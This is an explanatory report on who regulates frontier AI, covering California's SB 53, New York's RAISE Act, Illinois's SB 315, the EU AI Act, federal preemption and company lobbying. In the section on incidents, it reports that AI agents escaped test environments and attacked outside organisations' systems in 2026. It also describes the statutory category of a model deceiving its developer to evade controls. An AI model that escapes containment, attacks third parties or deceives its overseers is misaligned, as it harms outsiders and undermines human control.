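# Who Regulates Frontier AI: State, Federal and European Rules and the Lobbying over Them

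## The governments, the companies and the terms of the dispute

Frontier AI regulation is the law that applies to developers of the most capable artificial intelligence models. American states, including California and New York, have passed laws on the severe risks of these models, and the European Union covers the models in its AI Act. The US Congress has considered bills that would set national rules and override some state laws. Companies, investors and safety advocates (people and groups who press for rules against catastrophic harm from AI) lobby all of these governments, and much of the lobbying concerns which government should set the rules.

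### What counts as a frontier model

A law about "the most capable models" needs a test that a company can apply before it has built one. Lawmakers in California and Brussels both chose a compute threshold, which is a set number of arithmetic operations used in training. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that turn an input into an output. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or about 10^26.

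California set its threshold at 10^26 operations in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that used more computation than that, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. This depends on the computation that the developer itself has used or intends to use, so a start-up that lightly adjusts another firm's frontier model seems to fall outside the definition.

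The law places heavier duties on large frontier developers, those whose gross revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares an owner with it. A small laboratory with a rich parent company therefore counts as large, though one in which a rich company holds only a minority stake may not. The legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but it conceded in the same findings that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and need a law of their own.

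European law starts from what a model can do. The AI Act classes a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", according to *Article 51*, an online copy of that part of the Act from the European Commission, the EU's executive arm. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian figure. The Commission may also designate a model below that threshold. In an explanatory paper, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the Commission wrote that only a handful of companies then made models in this class.

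Both thresholds will become outdated as training methods improve, and the two systems update them differently. The Commission can change the European figure itself through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. It must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify this. A threshold based on computation makes coverage easy for developers to predict, since they plan and pay for the computation beforehand, but harder for outsiders to verify, because leading developers seldom publish the amount they use.

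### Who may make the rules

A US state needs no special permission to regulate AI, because states hold the "police power", a general power to govern for public health, safety and welfare that the federal government lacks (Congressional Research Service, *Federal Preemption*, 2023). A Californian statute also affects developers elsewhere in the world, who have to take it into account if they want Californian customers.

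The US Constitution limits how far states may burden trade with one another. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, has argued that some state AI laws exceed that limit because their burden on interstate commerce outweighs their safety benefits. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, finds the argument weak. In a 2023 case about pork, the Supreme Court decided that a state law generally survives such a challenge unless it deliberately favours in-state businesses, and the state AI laws in question treat all developers alike. An older precedent, about packing Arizona cantaloupes, suits the firm better, but the justices in that case distinguished the rule at issue from safety legislation. Bullock's reading looks sounder, though it is a prediction about how courts will rule.

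Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress can legislate only under the powers the Constitution lists, and for AI the obvious candidate is the power over commerce. *The Frontier Act*, the leading House bill, appears to have been written with that power in mind, since its purpose clause refers to AI "in interstate and foreign commerce".

Such a bill needs a majority in the House, in practice 60 of 100 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. The midterm elections of November 2026 gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate from January 2027, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Donald Trump, a Republican, remains president, so neither party can legislate alone.

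A president can do less without Congress than headlines have suggested. An executive order is an instruction to federal officials. In the order he signed on December 11, 2025, Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to withhold certain broadband grants from states whose AI laws it considers onerous. The order did not repeal any state law, and Bullock notes that it could not have. Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, made the same point, as LAist reported in *Trump seeks to preempt state AI laws via an executive order*. Federal agencies can displace state law with their own regulations, but only where Congress has given them the power, as A Better Balance explains in *An Introduction to Federal Preemption* (2017).

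Bullock thinks the grants give the federal government more leverage than the lawsuits. Rural conservative states need the money, while California and New York can forgo it and keep their laws. Using the grants this way may still fail. Axios' *Why Trump's AI executive order could crumble in court* (2025) reports legal experts' objection that the Constitution gives Congress the power to allocate federal funds. A president can also ask companies to cooperate. In June 2026 Mollenkamp, a reporter for CQ Roll Call, described a new order that set up voluntary federal reviews of frontier models.

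The European Union's central AI rule, the AI Act, is a regulation. *European Union regulations*, a guide from the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex, explains that this type of law binds every member state in full and takes effect without action by national parliaments. Member states may not add their own restrictions on AI systems unless the Act expressly allows it, according to a recital in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The EU has therefore already settled, for its own members, much of the question that Americans are fighting over.

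### Preemption, floors and ceilings

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. For example, when Congress largely deregulated domestic air travel in 1978, it kept states from regulating it instead by barring them from passing laws "related to a price, route, or service" of an airline. The Supreme Court later held that the statute prevented a state from enforcing guidelines on how airlines advertised their fares. Congress had not replaced the states' fare rules with its own. Preemption and federal regulation are separate choices, so a company can gain relief from state law without accepting much federal regulation.

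When Congress writes a national rule, it can set a floor or a ceiling. A floor is a minimum that leaves stricter state laws in force. Federal gift card law is a floor, so states may give shoppers more protection against fees and expiry dates. A ceiling bars states from requiring more. The federal meat inspection statute forbids state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the national ones, and in 2012 the Supreme Court struck down California slaughterhouse rules on that ground, even though slaughterhouses could have obeyed both the state and federal rules.

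The July 2026 summary of the FRONTIER Act from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the bill's Democratic co-author, describes a ceiling on state rules: the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk from frontier AI. In November Trahan proposed a floor instead. Lau and colleagues report that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not signed on to the changes by the start of December.

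Under a federal floor, somebody has to judge whether a state law is "more protective", a difficulty that Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists among its open questions. If a state demands faster incident reports but no outside audit, and the federal law demands the reverse, it is not obvious which law is more protective. In the federal statute on house purchases, Congress gave that judgment to a consumer protection agency.

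Congress may also preempt only part of state AI regulation. An earlier draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build AI systems but let them regulate how people use those systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In March 2026 the White House proposed a similar division to Congress, which would end state regulation of AI development but keep general laws on fraud and child protection, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). This division matters a great deal to frontier developers because most rules on catastrophic risk regulate development.

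The main argument for preemption is that a "patchwork" of state laws burdens companies. At a panel in December 2026, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, argued that companies need one consistent standard and that conflicting rules hurt small firms most. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, replied that states test ideas Congress can learn from, and that a three-year freeze is "a lifetime in AI". Keith (2026) reports both arguments in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

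State lawmakers introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, a figure that supporters of preemption often cite, but only 136 became law. MultiState's *Key Takeaways from the 2025 Elections and 2026 State Partisan Control* (2025) found that only a handful of those laws imposed broad duties on developers or on businesses that use AI. Most dealt with deepfakes, fraud and government's own use of the technology. For a frontier developer, the burden in 2025 therefore came from a few statutes. That burden could still grow. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November 2026, and conflicting rules in two large states would be costly even if the other 48 did nothing.

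### The companies

Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are platform companies. They own the search engines, office software, social networks and cloud data centres through which many people and businesses use AI, and they had large profits and experienced lobbyists long before today's models existed. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, are leading laboratories whose main business is building frontier models and selling access to them. The two groups' interests overlap because Google trains its own frontier models, Microsoft holds a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic.

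Most AI start-ups don't train models anywhere near the compute thresholds in frontier laws. They build products on other firms' models, so these laws affect them mainly through the price and availability of those models. Their investors do much of their political work. The most prominent, Andreessen Horowitz, presents itself as a voice for "little tech", although it has also invested in OpenAI and xAI.

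Open-weight developers publish a model's trained parameters for anyone to download and run. Meta did this with its Llama models, and the Chinese company DeepSeek does it too. A developer cannot recall parameters once others have copied them, so it is hard to meet any duty to monitor users or withdraw a dangerous model. Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023 by former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers, also publishes many of its models this way. It is the best known of the European laboratories, which compete with much richer American firms and whose home governments want them to succeed.

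Arguments about regulation often divide companies into incumbents and entrants. An incumbent already leads in AI models or in the platforms that distribute them, and an entrant is a newer or smaller company trying to compete with it. Companies can move between these groups quickly. OpenAI's founders started it as a non-profit in 2015, partly as a counterweight to Google, which was then the dominant company in AI research. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google had to catch up for a time. OpenAI and Anthropic now lead the field, and start-up founders in 2026 see them as the dominant incumbents.

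Other firms are both incumbents and challengers. Meta is an incumbent in social networks and has often been a challenger in AI models. Musk founded xAI only in 2023, yet it trains models of frontier size. Any claim that "incumbents want regulation" therefore needs to specify a date and a market. The legal categories don't identify the incumbents, because a $500 million revenue threshold sorts developers by revenue regardless of when they entered the market.

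### How they press their case

In direct lobbying, a company's own staff or hired lobbyists speak to legislators and officials, comment on drafts and propose wording. The company usually has to take its position under its own name. Trade associations let firms share the cost and the public exposure. When SB 53 was before the California Assembly, the committee's analysis listed Anthropic as a supporter. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta, opposed the bill unless it was amended. An association's letter is weaker evidence of any one company's view than a letter signed by that company, because it shows that some members cared enough to object and that the rest allowed the letter to go out.

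xAI and the US Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI statute, and the state replaced it with a milder one in May 2026, before any judge had ruled. This does not prove that the suits caused the change, but it shows why a company might sue without being sure of winning.

Election spending seeks to influence who holds office, mainly through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Butler (2025), in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, claimed that AI companies had put hundreds of millions of dollars into political committees that year alone. He runs a privacy group that opposes preemption, and he gave no breakdown of the figure.

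A company can use all of these methods at once and at several levels of government, which makes its real preference hard to infer from any single letter or donation. This report examines whether California, Washington or Brussels requires the most of frontier developers, and whether the answer changes when judged by enforcement instead of the text of the rules. It also examines which companies, investors and advocates want the decision made at which level, and whether they keep that view when another party takes power there. Finally, it considers whether firms in the same position behaved the same way in earlier fights over privacy, the internet and the control of corporations.

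## Why a company prefers one level of government to another

The simplest explanation of where a company lobbies is that it wants the decision made wherever the resulting rules will cost it least. For frontier developers, where that is depends on the unusual fact that they train a model once and then sell it everywhere.

### Why the strictest rule on training applies everywhere

Training is among the most expensive steps in making a frontier model, and developers offer the same trained model in Texas, California and France. If California required developers to leave certain material out of the training data, a developer could train a second model with that material for the other 49 states. But it would then pay for training twice to avoid a much smaller cost, so in practice it will train one model that follows California's rule.

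Rules on how a model is used are easier to meet separately in each jurisdiction than rules on how it is trained. A company can show a notice, check ages or switch off a feature for users in one state without changing the product in others. Rules that require adjusting a finished model fall between the two, because a developer can adjust the model for one market without repeating the main training run.

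The political scientist David Vogel called the spread of strict rules through trade the "California effect." As Vogel and Kagan (2002) explain in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, a firm that exports to a large, strict market must meet its standards. The firm then saves money by making all its products the same way, and it has a reason to want those standards at home, where they would burden competitors that have not adapted. The effect is most likely when the rule concerns the product itself, when the strict market is large compared with the exporter's home market, when compliance costs little relative to the sales at stake, and when the exporter's main foreign market is much stricter than its home market.

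The condition about products may be less of an obstacle for AI than for goods such as steel, even though many frontier rules concern how a developer tests and secures its models. Vogel and Kagan report that rules on production methods seldom spread through trade. They cite Fritz Scharpf's example of steel, which is the same whether or not the furnace has emission controls. A steelmaker can run a clean furnace in one country and a dirty one in another, and the strict country often has no legal way to block imports of steel from the dirty one. With frontier AI, a government can make access to its customers depend on how a developer trained its model, wherever the training took place, and the developer has only one training run to bring into compliance.

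Bradford applied similar reasoning to the European Union's influence on companies worldwide in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). In a shorter version, *Exporting Standards* (2014), she argues that a government can set global rules if it has a large market, officials who can enforce the rules, a preference for strict ones, and something to regulate that cannot move away. Companies must also find it impractical to keep different standards for different markets, which she calls non-divisibility. A duty attached to selling in Europe is harder to escape than a tax on European data centres, because companies can move their capital but not their consumers. Both articles predate today's models, so applying non-divisibility to training runs is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

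The California effect appears weaker where companies can divide their operations. *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?* (Fredriksson and Millimet, 2002) studied what each state's industry spent on reducing pollution between 1977 and 1994, and found that California had at best a minor influence on the other states. A company can fit a filter to a factory in one state only, so this result is weak evidence about a product that is identical everywhere.

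The complaint about a "patchwork" of state laws therefore applies more strongly to rules on use than to rules on training. If five states each require a different notice that costs $4 million to build and maintain, the company pays $20 million. If they instead set training rules of increasing strictness, the company pays only for the strictest, as long as meeting that one also satisfies the rest. But Bradford points out that one government may be stricter on one aspect of a product and another government on a different aspect. A firm that cannot separate its markets may then have to meet a combination stricter than any single government wanted.

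### What a ceiling or a floor is worth to a developer

In this invented example, a large frontier developer expects the strictest state rule to cost it $50 million a year with probability 0.6 and $20 million a year otherwise. Its expected cost is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 20, or $38 million a year. Congress is considering a federal rule that would cost it $30 million a year.

| | Strict state rule (probability 0.6) | Mild state rule (probability 0.4) | Expected cost |
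|---|---|---|---|
| No federal law | $50 million | $20 million | $38 million |
| Federal ceiling | $30 million | $30 million | $30 million |
| Federal floor | $50 million | $30 million | $42 million |

With a ceiling, the developer pays $30 million whatever the states would have done, which saves it $8 million on average. With a floor, it still pays $50 million if a state passes the strict rule, and otherwise pays $30 million instead of $20 million. The floor therefore costs the developer $4 million more on average than no federal law, so a company can support a federal bill and then oppose it after an amendment changes only the preemption clause.

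Whether the developer prefers the ceiling depends on how likely it thinks the strict state rule is. If it put the chance at one in ten, its expected cost without a federal law would be $23 million, so it should oppose the ceiling. It starts to prefer the ceiling once the chance passes one in three.

*Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution*, a 1985 article by Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian, tries to explain why Congress began to pass national air pollution laws in the 1960s, when environmental groups had little organisation in Washington. It argues that carmakers and other industries would have preferred no regulation at all, but came to want a federal law once states threatened to pass stricter and inconsistent ones. If the same is true of AI, developers should show little interest in federal rules until a large state acts, and the federal bills they support should preempt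 state law.

A floor can still suit a developer if it reduces the pressure on state legislators to pass strict rules. In the example, the floor becomes cheaper than no federal law if passing it cuts the chance of a strict state rule from 0.6 to below 0.4. A ceiling also carries a risk, because a later Congress can raise the federal requirement. If the developer sees a one in four chance that Congress will replace the $30 million rule with one costing $70 million, the ceiling's expected cost is $40 million, and the developer does better by leaving the matter to the states. How strongly a company supports preemption should therefore depend on who it expects to control Congress.

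European rules also affect this calculation. If the EU already requires the developer to spend $50 million on the same work for its one model, a federal ceiling saves it nothing. The ceiling is worth most to companies when states require things that the EU does not.

Some companies have wanted federal law for nearly the opposite reason. Vogel and Kagan note that American firms with plants in strict states often pressed for national pollution rules so that competitors in laxer states would bear the same costs. A federal minimum standard would satisfy such a firm. Johnston's *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization* (2014) makes a related argument that older industrial states already moving to regulate air pollution gained an advantage by having Congress impose minimum standards on less developed states. Johnston thinks Congress never did the same for climate change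 because most states would have lost by it. The motive to bind competitors in laxer states should be weaker in frontier AI, since California's law already reaches developers in Texas.

### Exempt entrants and the costs of rivals

The example can also include a start-up that is too small for either the state or the federal rule to cover. It would pay nothing in every row of the table, so its own compliance costs give it no reason to prefer one level of government to another.

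A start-up is no longer indifferent if it expects to grow. A founder who sees an even chance of crossing the revenue line faces half the large developer's expected costs, $19 million without a federal law and $15 million with a ceiling, so should mildly favour the ceiling. If the federal bill left out the exemption and cost every developer $1 million, a start-up with no prospect of growing that large would prefer to keep the state laws.

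A start-up's interest also depends on what it sells. One that builds on the large developer's model may pay part of the $50 million through higher prices, so it has a reason to want the ceiling, but one that sells a competing model might be glad to see its larger rival pay. Investors who claim to speak for all start-ups are therefore choosing among conflicting interests.

A large company can gain by raising its rivals' costs. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, analysed a market with one dominant firm and many small competitors. A dominant firm that cuts its prices to drive out competitors loses money while it waits for them to fail. If it can raise their costs instead, it gains at once, because they produce less and the market price rises. A compulsory product standard can raise competitors' costs, sometimes at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

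In Salop and Scheffman's model, raising rivals' costs benefits a dominant firm if the market price, with the firm's output unchanged, rises by more than its average cost. Suppose a new standard adds $1 to the dominant firm's cost per unit and burdens small firms enough to push the price up by $3. The dominant firm then earns $2 more on each unit. The price rises most when customers have few alternatives and keep buying.

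Frontier rules fit this model imperfectly. A safety assessment costs about the same whether an AI model has one million users or a hundred million, so it is mainly a fixed cost, which does not directly raise the price at which a small firm will serve one more customer. Hviid and Olczak observe in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that the traditional theory concentrated on variable costs, which rise with output. Fixed costs can still help a dominant firm by driving out small competitors or deterring new ones. A duty that costs $30 million a year takes 0.3% of revenue from a company with $10 billion in sales and 5% from one with $600 million.

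Rules with a real safety purpose can also have this effect. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman: drug approval, which large firms can afford more easily than small innovators, and the American banking reforms of 2010, after which many smaller banks closed. A revenue threshold like the one in California's law limits this effect by exempting many challengers from the heavier duties. An incumbent that wanted to use such a law against entrants would have to lobby for a lower threshold or fewer exemptions, at whichever level of government covered the most rivals. Lobbying by incumbents for generous exemptions would be evidence against this explanation of their behaviour.

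### Which companies can win, and where

A company also has to consider its chances of success. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why a few firms with a lot at stake often defeat a much larger public. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a law would cost five developers $50 million each and would be worth $1 to each of 300 million people. The public's total gain of $300 million would exceed the developers' total loss of $250 million. Each developer would still have good reason to hire lobbyists, but nobody would spend an afternoon lobbying over $1, and everyone could hope that somebody else would do the work. If Olson is right, the largest developers are likely to lobby wherever a rule threatens them, while thousands of small start-ups are likely to do little until an investor with stakes in many of them pays for the lobbying.

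George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) turned the politics of organised producers into a general theory. Industries can offer politicians votes and money, and politicians can offer regulation in return. Stigler concluded that an industry normally obtains its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit." Readers came to call this regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that he never used the phrase in the article. ProMarket (2021) traces Stigler's confidence in compact producer groups to Olson. But Stigler wrote that economists had no satisfactory theory of group behaviour, and offered as a plausible conjecture that a more concentrated industry can put more resources into lobbying.

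Stigler thought that established firms would usually rather have the government limit entry to their industry than give them cash, because new firms would arrive to share the cash. He noted that the federal agency in charge of airlines had not admitted any new major carriers since its creation in 1938. In interstate trucking, the number of licensed carriers fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to 16,000 in 1959, while freight traffic grew enormously. Railways also used state governments, helping to shape their limits on the weight of lorries. In Texas and Louisiana, a lorry that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, could carry only half the load allowed to one that served a single station.

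Stigler argued that nobody can effectively regulate one part of an integrated market. If the business executives of one state raised their pay by restricting entry to their occupation, employers would recruit elsewhere. He found that professions with national markets, such as engineering and accountancy, had at most partial state licensing. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that wanted protection from competitors would need it from the federal government. The analogy is incomplete, though, because a state can apply its law to outside developers who want customers there.

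He also recognised that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. When the government limited oil imports, it gave the smallest refineries quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day and the largest only 3.8%. The lighter duties for smaller AI developers follow a similar pattern, and the idea that the biggest firms write the rules cannot explain them.

Peltzman's model, in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), explains why no group gets everything it wants. A politician who seeks votes gives an industry favours until the next favour would lose more support among consumers than it would gain from the industry. Companies should therefore expect to accept some federal duties in exchange for preemption, and more of them when the public is following the issue. They should also prefer whichever government has the fewest voters and organised opponents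 who care about the subject.

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones followed the same competition over time. They call an institution with authority over an issue a "venue", and they argue that groups who lose in one venue try to move the issue to another, often by changing how people understand it. In the 1950s, a federal commission and a sympathetic congressional committee controlled American nuclear power and treated it as a promising industry. Opponents later took it to the courts, the states and other committees as a safety issue. In AI, a company that wants a decision in Washington has reason to talk about competition with China, a national matter, while its opponents in a state capital have reason to talk about harm to local families. Their argument also implies that both sides will change their views on states' rights when the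 other party takes control of a venue.

### Allies, beliefs and officials

Companies rarely ask for a rule by saying it will hurt their competitors. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) explains how they can benefit from a moral case made by others instead. Baptists supported laws that closed bars on Sundays because they objected to drinking, and bootleggers supported the same laws because they sold liquor illegally when the bars were shut. Yandle had reviewed proposed regulations as a government economist, and was surprised that industry representatives sometimes feared he would succeed in removing costly ones. In an early example of a choice between local and national rules, he says London's weavers obtained a clause in Magna Carta that required all cloth in the kingdom to match the London dimensions.

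In frontier AI, safety advocates would be the Baptists and a developer that already runs the required tests would be the bootlegger. The two can agree on what a rule should require and still disagree about which government should have final authority. Advocates who want states to be able to set stricter rules would probably ask for a federal floor, while the developer in the worked example would want a ceiling, which would prevent states from doing so.

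The theory is easy to overuse, because almost any company that supports a regulation can be called a bootlegger. Yandle called his original version "crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*. A better test is whether the company defends the parts of a bill that burden its competitors and tries to remove the parts that burden it.

None of these theories accounts well enough for people who act from conviction or for reasons of their own. ProMarket, marking fifty years since Stigler's article, lists overclaiming among the article's main weaknesses. Voters may support AI rules because a disaster frightened them, and legislators may oppose federal preemption because they believe in states' rights. Officials also have their own interests. Yandle observed that regulators favour simple, uniform rules partly because these are easy to enforce and leave fewer chances to make a mistake. He also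 cites research which found that the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, changed its behaviour with the political makeup of the congressional committees that oversaw it. Elliott and his colleagues attributed the severity of the 1970 Clean Air Act partly to rivalry between presidential hopefuls who each wanted credit for protecting the environment.

Company leaders can also believe what they say about safety. Compliance costs alone do not easily explain why a developer would ask for a federal floor, or for a state law that will cost it more than its competitors. The developer may think the rule is necessary, or it may hope to please its staff or prevent something stricter, and its public letters would look much the same in each case. Its conduct after an election that makes national rules likely to be stricter than state ones is more informative, because a company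 that supports national rules on principle should continue to do so, while one that was minimising its costs should begin to favour state rules.

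## What state laws require of frontier developers

How much a developer could save through a federal ceiling depends on what states already require. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models. California acted first with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, and the other two states borrowed most of its structure.

### California's definition of catastrophic risk

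SB 53 places most of its duties on large frontier developers, and nearly all of those duties concern "catastrophic risk". The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

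The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

The legal definition of catastrophic risk excludes most of the harms people complain about in AI. A chatbot that gives thousands of people bad medical advice does not meet it, because the harm does not come from one incident. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes risks from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, and from lawful federal government activity.

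### The published framework

A large frontier developer must write and publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it manages catastrophic risk. The law lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including how the developer decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased parameters from theft. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

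California lets each developer choose its own danger thresholds and safeguards, then requires it to follow the framework in which it sets them out. Suppose one company promises in its framework that outside biologists will examine any model that passes a certain score on a virology test. If the company releases such a model without the examination, it breaks the law. A competitor that promises only internal testing could legally release a similar model without outside review. A cautious company therefore has some reason to promise less, although it would have to do so publicly and justify any later weakening of its commitments.

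The legislature noted in its findings that the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily. For those companies, SB 53's requirement to follow a framework is a greater burden than its requirement to write one.

### Reports on released and internal models

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and disclose to what extent outside evaluators took part. A company can put all of this in the "system card" that it may already publish with a new model. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it explains why and keeps the full version for five years.

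A model that a company uses only internally needs no transparency report, because the law treats a model as deployed only when a third party can use it. Sharing a model with someone mainly to help develop or test it does not count as deployment. For internal use, a large developer must instead send confidential summaries of any catastrophic risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it specifies.

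SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers may not mislead the public about whether they follow their own frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

### Incidents and whistleblowers

Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

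The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's parameters or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized also counts. The only category that requires no actual harm covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

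Events in 2026 showed the limits of this definition. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and attacked the systems of outside organisations. Such an escape could be alarming but not reportable, because an agent can break out of a hacking test and attack a stranger's servers without injuring anyone or deceiving its developer.

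Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary that does not identify the companies. The office may let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of California's if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. If Congress passed such a rule, companies could avoid reporting the same incident twice, even if federal law did not preempt California's.

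SB 53's whistleblower provisions protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not stop such an employee from telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a breach of the law, or punish them for doing so. The provisions do not cover disclosures to journalists. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports each quarter with directors and officers, except any whom a report accuses.

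An employee who sues has to show that the disclosure contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the disclosure. A successful employee may recover legal fees.

### Penalties

Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation, depending on severity. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.01% of a year's sales. The law does not specify how to count violations, so the total penalty for a long-running breach is uncertain. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the civil penalties apply only to large ones.

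California's SB 53 overrides any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Many California politicians oppose this kind of preemption when Congress proposes it for the states.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, and signed an amendment she had negotiated with lawmakers on March 27, 2026. The law firm Wiley gives this chronology in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced the original text with one that follows SB 53 closely, often word for word. The amended law uses SB 53's compute and revenue thresholds and its definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the codified version in the New York State Senate's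 *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

New York's amending bill, published by the State Senate, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company cannot gain time by delaying its formal conclusion.

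The state is also setting up an office for frontier AI within its Department of Financial Services. A large developer needs the office's agreement to use a different schedule for its internal-use summaries, whereas in California it only has to announce the schedule. Large developers share the cost of the office.

Large developers must also register in New York. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, which they must renew every two years or when the information changes. The statement lists the company's name, its offices and its contacts for the government. A privately held developer must also list everyone who owns 5% or more of it. WXXI News reported in October 2026 that developers had to register from November, before the rest of the law takes effect.

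New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation, as in California, but $3 million for each later one. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that the final act, unlike California's law, has no whistleblower protections. The act also exempts accredited New York colleges and universities when they do academic research.

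### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the act requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, which neither California nor New York requires. The act also has rules on the auditor's access, record-keeping and publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

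In these audits, the auditor reports on whether the developer is implementing its own framework, as required, according to Ya Libnan's *Newsom’s big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. The audits will probably not reveal whether a model is safe. In the earlier example, an auditor could find that the company skipped the biologists' examination it had promised, but would pass the competitor that never promised one.

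Illinois protects whistleblowers, as California does, and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, as New York does. Developers must report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general (Illinois Senate Republicans, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026). The disclosure and whistleblower duties begin on January 1, 2027, and the framework and audit duties begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act sets a separate penalty limit for repeat violations (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

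| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 (registration from November 2026) | January 1, 2027 (framework and audits from January 1, 2028) |
| Thresholds | 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Same as California | 10^26 operations; heavier duties for large developers |
| Framework and release reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
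| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | Regular |
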